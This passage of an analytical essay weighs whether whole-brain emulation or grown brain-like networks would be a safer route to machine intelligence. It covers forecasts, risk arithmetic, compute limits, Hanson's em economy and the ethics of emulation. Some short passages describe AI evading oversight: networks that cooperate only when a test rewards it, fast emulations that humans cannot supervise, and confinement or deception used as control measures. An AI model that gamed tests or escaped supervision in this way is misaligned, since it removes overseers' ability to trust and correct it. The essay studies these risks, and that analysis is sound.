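The author accepts that spending on the scale of AI research would change the dates, but doubts that such spending will come before AGI. That seems right for now, since investors can already earn money from AI and would wait decades for an emulated person. A convincing emulation of a fly in the early 2030s might change their minds. AI could also help before it becomes general, particularly with proofreading. Schons expects only limited gains overall, because speeding up a few steps does little for a process with dozens of interdependent steps.

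### No timetable for growing a brain

The developmental route seems to have no comparable roadmap and no agreed measure of progress. Emulation has a fixed target and measurable quantities, such as neurons mapped, dollars per neuron and operations per second. Forecasters can extrapolate from trends in these quantities, though their forecasts may be wrong.

Nobody knows how many growth rules a brain needs, so biologists can't say what fraction of them they have found. Knowing the three rules behind the fly's eye, for instance, doesn't let them estimate how many more the rest of the fly would take. The size of artificial grown networks is also a poor measure of progress, because some have performed worse after growing larger. A better measure might be the share of a fly's connections that a growth model can predict in parts of the brain that its makers did not use to build the model. Complete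 fly maps now make that test possible.

The order of events is easier to predict than the dates for a growth process that closely follows human biology. Such a process needs more rules than an emulation, so it would probably come later. Even at five times normal speed, which the memo estimates is about the fastest a human emulation could run, a twenty-year upbringing would take four years.

An abstract growth program could be found much sooner, or never. The search requires only computers, so an AI that could do research would not have to wait for cells to mature or tissue to expand.

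## Would machine intelligence be safer if it came from a brain?

Many people who worry about AI have hoped that emulation would come first. An AI designed from scratch might pursue almost any goal, while an emulation would start with the motives of a particular person. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports an informal poll at a 2009 Singularity Summit workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. Such a poll is weak evidence, so the case for emulation depends on the reasons behind it.

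### Why a copy might be safer

If a person's affections and conscience depend on the brain's wiring and chemistry, an accurate copy of that brain will have them too, so nobody would have to define kindness formally.

A copy would also be familiar, because psychologists already know a good deal about how people respond to boredom, flattery and money. Salamon suggests using that knowledge to choose whom to scan and to design institutions that give emulations good reasons to cooperate. A copy of a fairly clever person should start out fairly clever, whereas the makers of other AI may discover what it can do only after building it.

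Many copies of trusted people could then do safety work. Byrnes has suggested that fast copies might spend centuries of subjective time working out how to control more powerful AI. Salamon adds that they could help monitor AI systems that are less like humans. Governments might ban other advanced AI and rely on emulations instead, or engineers might gradually enhance an emulation until it was superintelligent. Byrnes lists that last idea without claiming it would be possible or safe.

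### Errors, coercion and power

All these advantages depend on an accurate copy, and small chemical errors can change a person's character. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and that changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be coherent but behave like someone permanently on a drug. Uploading a person could quite possibly produce someone "effectively drunk or insane", according to the memo.

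Modellers could make an emulation less safe when they fill gaps in a brain scan. If they can't measure how some part of the brain works, they may train an artificial substitute until the whole model performs well. This training favours whatever improves performance, whether or not a human brain works that way. The emulation could become more capable while becoming less like the person its makers had decided to trust.

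Even a perfect copy would depend on whoever controlled its computer. A human employee can resign or call the police, but the owner of an emulation could save it, try to talk it into something, restore the saved version and try again. Suppose an argument has a 1 in 200 chance of working each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

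A thief with a copy of the file could do the same. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think that whether researchers should develop emulation openly depends on computer security. Openness appears to make the technology safer if emulations can run on secure machines, but it may make it more dangerous if computers will always be easy to break into. They tentatively favour openness.

Having human values also does not guarantee that someone will use great power well. Plenty of rulers loved their families and treated their subjects appallingly, and no one has ever been able to copy and speed up their own mind. Dividing authority among emulations of several people would help, but a thousand copies of one person would share the same blind spots. The memo expresses doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI, because researchers can see much more of what goes on inside a language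 model than inside a person. An emulation's owners could also read out every synapse, but would have had far less practice interpreting what they saw.

### What would arrive before a full emulation?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warns that research aimed at emulation may first produce brain-inspired AI, because researchers could apply a few of the brain's principles without copying a particular brain. Such an AI would lack the advantages of a copy, since it needn't have any person's motives. Bostrom thinks it might be the least safe kind of AI, because its makers could get it to work while only partly understanding it. He has also suggested that a crude emulation, whose mind would be distorted and only roughly human, would probably come before a faithful one.

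Emulation would not remove the need to deal with other AI either. Someone would probably still build a more powerful system later, so the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if ordinary AI comes first, e the risk from the arrival of emulations, and b the risk from AI that comes after them. Emulation first is safer only if

e + (1 − e) × b < a

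For example, if a is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent, b has to be below about 15.8 per cent, so emulations would have to make the later transition noticeably safer to compensate for their own danger.

The case for pursuing emulation is weaker still if the work might produce brain-inspired AI first. Suppose the total risk is 12 per cent if emulation comes first, 20 per cent if ordinary AI does and 30 per cent if brain-inspired AI does. Pushing for emulation would then reduce the risk only if it had more than about a 56 per cent chance of producing emulation before brain-inspired AI. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that pursuing emulation could increase the total risk even if emulation itself would be safer than ordinary AI.

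Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser reported on a workshop, held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, that considered whether whole-brain emulation (WBE) would be a safer route to machine intelligence. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes their conclusion that humanity "should not accelerate WBE-related tech". The group's most important tiebreaker was its view that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The group had little confidence in the alternative, though, and put the chance of a good outcome at about 14 per cent if AI not based on emulation came first.

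The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it gathered these opinions. One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked whether the argument about timing applied equally to ordinary AI research, and a defender of the report agreed that it did. The argument is weaker now, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI whether or not anyone pursues emulation.

### Mapping the drives without the learning algorithm

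Byrnes thinks that mapping the brain's wiring would be good for safety, even if trying to emulate a brain might not be. He bases this on his view that the cortex learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives. A map of an adult cortex would mostly show what the animal had learned, much as a list of trained weights does for an artificial network. It would reveal little about the learning algorithm, which Byrnes considers the dangerous part. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, some of which underlie human social instincts, and he thinks a map would greatly help researchers work out what they do.

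He wants researchers to understand those instincts before they understand the cortex. If they understood the cortex first, people could build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. An emulation built at that point might have the original person's intelligence but the wrong drives, which would remove most of the reason for wanting one.

Byrnes largely accepts Bostrom's worry. He expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AI, and that someone probably would. But if a complete map of the human brain already existed by then, he thinks emulation might arrive a year or two before brain-like AI, given enough effort and luck.

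Critics of emulation research reply that partial results could be dangerous even if nobody understood them. For example, a company might take an accurate model of mouse cortex, enlarge it and train it like any other network. Byrnes considers copying a brain without understanding it impractical, and compares it to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor. By his account, the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time that way.

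His argument depends on his theory of the cortex being right. If the cortex contains a lot of useful innate structure, a map would reveal some of it, and AI designers could borrow it, as Zador hopes they will. The map would then help both safety and capability, and nobody knows in what proportion.

### Why growth rules spread more easily

The spillover problem is worse for the developmental route. A brain scan is mostly facts about one individual, and running it would take thousands of chips. A growth rule would be useful to anyone who wanted to build a different mind. It could also be far smaller than an emulation, as a genome is, which would make it much easier to steal or publish.

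An emulation project could at least try to keep its intermediate results secret until it had a complete copy of someone trustworthy. A project developing an abstract growth program couldn't do the same, because it wouldn't be copying a particular person. The program is itself a form of brain-inspired AI, and every improvement makes it more useful to people who don't care about safety.

The risk of theft is less alarming for now, for two reasons. Artificial grown networks are still far behind ordinary ones, so there is little worth stealing. And a faithful model of human growth would produce a newborn, which a thief would have to raise. Neither reason would apply to a successful abstract program that learned quickly.

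### How much would emulation research speed up AI?

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. It multiplies two guesses, the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience (3 per cent) and the share of a year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million would buy (7 per cent):

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days

The full range is 0.2 to 4 days. The first guess comes partly from a list of major advances in AI, few of which owed much to neuroscience. The second assumes that the relevant research costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but elsewhere the memo puts all basic neuroscience at only about $500 million. At that figure, $100 million would buy 20 per cent, and the answer would rise to about two days.

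More seriously, the estimate assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than the average dollar spent on this kind of neuroscience. Past research is a poor guide because nobody has yet come close to emulating a mammal. If a $100 million project had even a 1 per cent chance of finding something that brought AI forward by five years, the expected effect would be 18 days. The memo considers a sudden breakthrough, but divides the credit for it across all of neuroscience. "About a day" is therefore reasonable for mapping a few more neurons, but much less so for a project whose researchers expect to discover how the cortex learns.

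The same memo doubts that the money would buy much safety. It imagines that AI exists that could finish an emulation in T = 12 months, but governments have halted further AI development. The halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. If earlier spending brings emulation forward by Δ = 0.3 months, the chance that this makes the difference is roughly

hΔ × e^(−hT)

This peaks at about 0.9 per cent, when h = 1/T. The author uses 0.3 per cent, because the halt is unlikely to have exactly the length that makes the speed-up most valuable. He then multiplies by a 1 per cent chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time. By this estimate, spending $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million.

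Almost all the inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 12 months. If governments halted AI before it could do most of the research, emulation would still be decades away, and early funding might save years instead of a week or two. That is probably the best argument for funding emulation now, though the halt would also have to last for decades.

### How many copies could the world run?

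At 20,000 H100 chips per emulation, the memo gives these limits:

| End of year | World AI computing, in H100 equivalents | Emulations using all of it | Emulations using 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

The chip totals come from a forecast called AI 2027. If deleting weak synapses is harmful, each emulation needs about 40,000 chips and the estimated numbers of emulations halve. Counting other chips as H100 equivalents based on their arithmetic speed could also be misleading, because memory is the limit for an emulation.

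Twenty emulations running at their likely maximum of five times human speed would do the work of 100 people, but each would need 20 years to do a century of thinking. Fitting centuries of safety research into a short crisis therefore looks unrealistic on foreseeable hardware. The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

A few emulations could still be valuable if a task required a particular person, or if people wanted to study how human values work. According to the memo, the second use is mostly unnecessary because researchers can interview living people, and language models already contain detailed information about what humans value. But a model can describe compassion accurately without being motivated by anything like it. An emulation might show how compassion works as a motive, if it were built early enough for people to use the findings.

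### Where would a grown mind get its values?

A grown system would not copy a particular person whose character its makers could check beforehand. Its values would depend on its inherited drives and its upbringing. An accurate model of human development should produce human social instincts even if nobody understood them, just as an embryo does. It should also produce the full human range of temperaments, including some that nobody would want in a powerful machine.

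The growth model's accuracy would be hard to confirm. An error could weaken a circuit for sympathy but leave language and planning intact. The child might then learn to say the right things and show the difference only years later, when it could gain by hurting someone. Its makers might also cause such an error by changing the growth rule to increase intelligence, since many genes affect several parts of the brain.

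To rule this out, they would need to know how the genome builds the circuits behind social instincts, and how those circuits steer learning. Byrnes says that the relevant parts of the brain contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Not all of them matter for social behaviour, and cheaper wiring maps could speed up the work, but researchers who knew what a finished circuit does would still need to learn how it grows.

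An abstract growth program starts with no social instincts. During an evolutionary search, its makers could reward networks that cooperate, but this might favour networks that cooperate only when the test rewards it. They could also try to build in drives by hand, as Byrnes proposes for brain-like AI. The safety would then come from the drives, and growing the network would add another way for them to go wrong.

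Upbringing alone would not solve the problem. Human parents can rely on a baby's instincts to make it want their company and approval, but a system without those instincts might treat the same lessons as mere information. The developmental route does have one practical advantage, which is that its makers could raise several individuals, test them for years and copy only the one they trusted most. They would have to test the adult they meant to copy, because running the same developmental rule again could produce a different character.

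### Hanson's economy of copied workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world in which emulations become cheap before other AI can replace human workers. Employers copy the most productive people, so most emulated workers descend from perhaps a thousand originals or fewer. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the hardware. Hanson expects the typical worker to run at about 1,000 times human speed and the economy to double every month or so.

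Ordinary humans could not compete with emulations for jobs and would have to live on their investments. They would also struggle to supervise emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, for whom a week of parliamentary debate would feel like 19 years. Employers would select the copies that worked hardest and complained least, so competition might remove the safety benefit of human motives.

By the memo's estimates, the first emulations would be too expensive to copy as workers. Running one would cost about $40,000 an hour at one to five times human speed, so an hour of emulated work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Costs would have to fall 40- to 200-fold to match that. If they fell tenfold every 6.5 years, the slower of Sandberg and Bostrom's two trends for computing, this would take about 10 to 15 years. Other AI would also have to remain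 worse or more expensive than emulations until then, which looks unlikely given how far ahead it already is.

Hanson's scenario is still useful as a warning about what cheap copying does to bargaining power. He answers the charge that it is dystopian by pointing out that emulated workers need not suffer hunger or disease, and that pleasant virtual surroundings would cost little. Many might sincerely say they were content, but that would be weak reassurance if employers had chosen whom to copy partly for their willingness to say so.

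### Animals, failed copies and infants

If an emulation can suffer, the harm could begin with the first emulated animals, long before anyone scans a human. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* notes that some people hope virtual animals could replace real ones in laboratories. Replacing them would not help animals if the virtual ones felt the same pain.

Sandberg considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, he argues, someone who pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse has the same cruel impulse. This argument concerns the person doing the pinching, so it applies even if the emulation feels nothing, but it does not settle how much protection the emulation deserves for its own sake.

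Some philosophers and neuroscientists reply that software can't feel anything, however closely it copies a brain, because consciousness depends on the physical tissue. If they are right, caution wastes some effort and may delay useful medicine. But a computer can run the same painful experiment a million times, so carelessness could cause suffering on a huge scale if they are wrong. Caution seems the better policy while nobody can tell who is right, particularly where it takes little effort. For example, researchers could block the output of an emulation's pain neurons, though this assumes they know which activity amounts to pain.

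Early human emulations may also be faulty. A volunteer can agree to the risk before the scan, but a confused or terrified copy may be unable to ask anyone to stop. Pausing the copy would stop any suffering, and its makers could keep the file until they knew how to repair it. Testing their methods thoroughly on animals first would reduce the danger, but it would shift some of the risk to the animals.

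The developmental route might create many more damaged minds, because a search for a good growth rule, like the one by Plantec and colleagues, can take more than a million attempts. This raises little moral concern when the networks have a few dozen neurons. Sandberg once reflected that an artificial network he was working with was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he squashed by walking across the floor, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about. A search on the same scale with human-sized brains could produce a million infant minds, most of them with something badly wrong.

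Researchers could end most runs before the simulated brain became active, or search with small pieces of tissue that almost certainly feel nothing. But to learn whether a growth rule produces a kind adult, they would have to let some of the infants grow up. Human children don't consent to being born either, but their parents can't restart them to see whether a different upbringing works better.

Safety and decent treatment can also conflict. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes the dangers of creating AI that threatens humanity and of mistreating AI that merits moral consideration. Confining a system, deceiving it to see how it behaves, and editing its motives are sensible precautions with a dangerous machine, but they would be serious wrongs against a person. A scanned volunteer could agree to some of them in advance, and the copy would remember agreeing.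 A mind that was grown rather than copied could not consent until it was old enough to understand the question, and by then its makers would already have chosen its drives.
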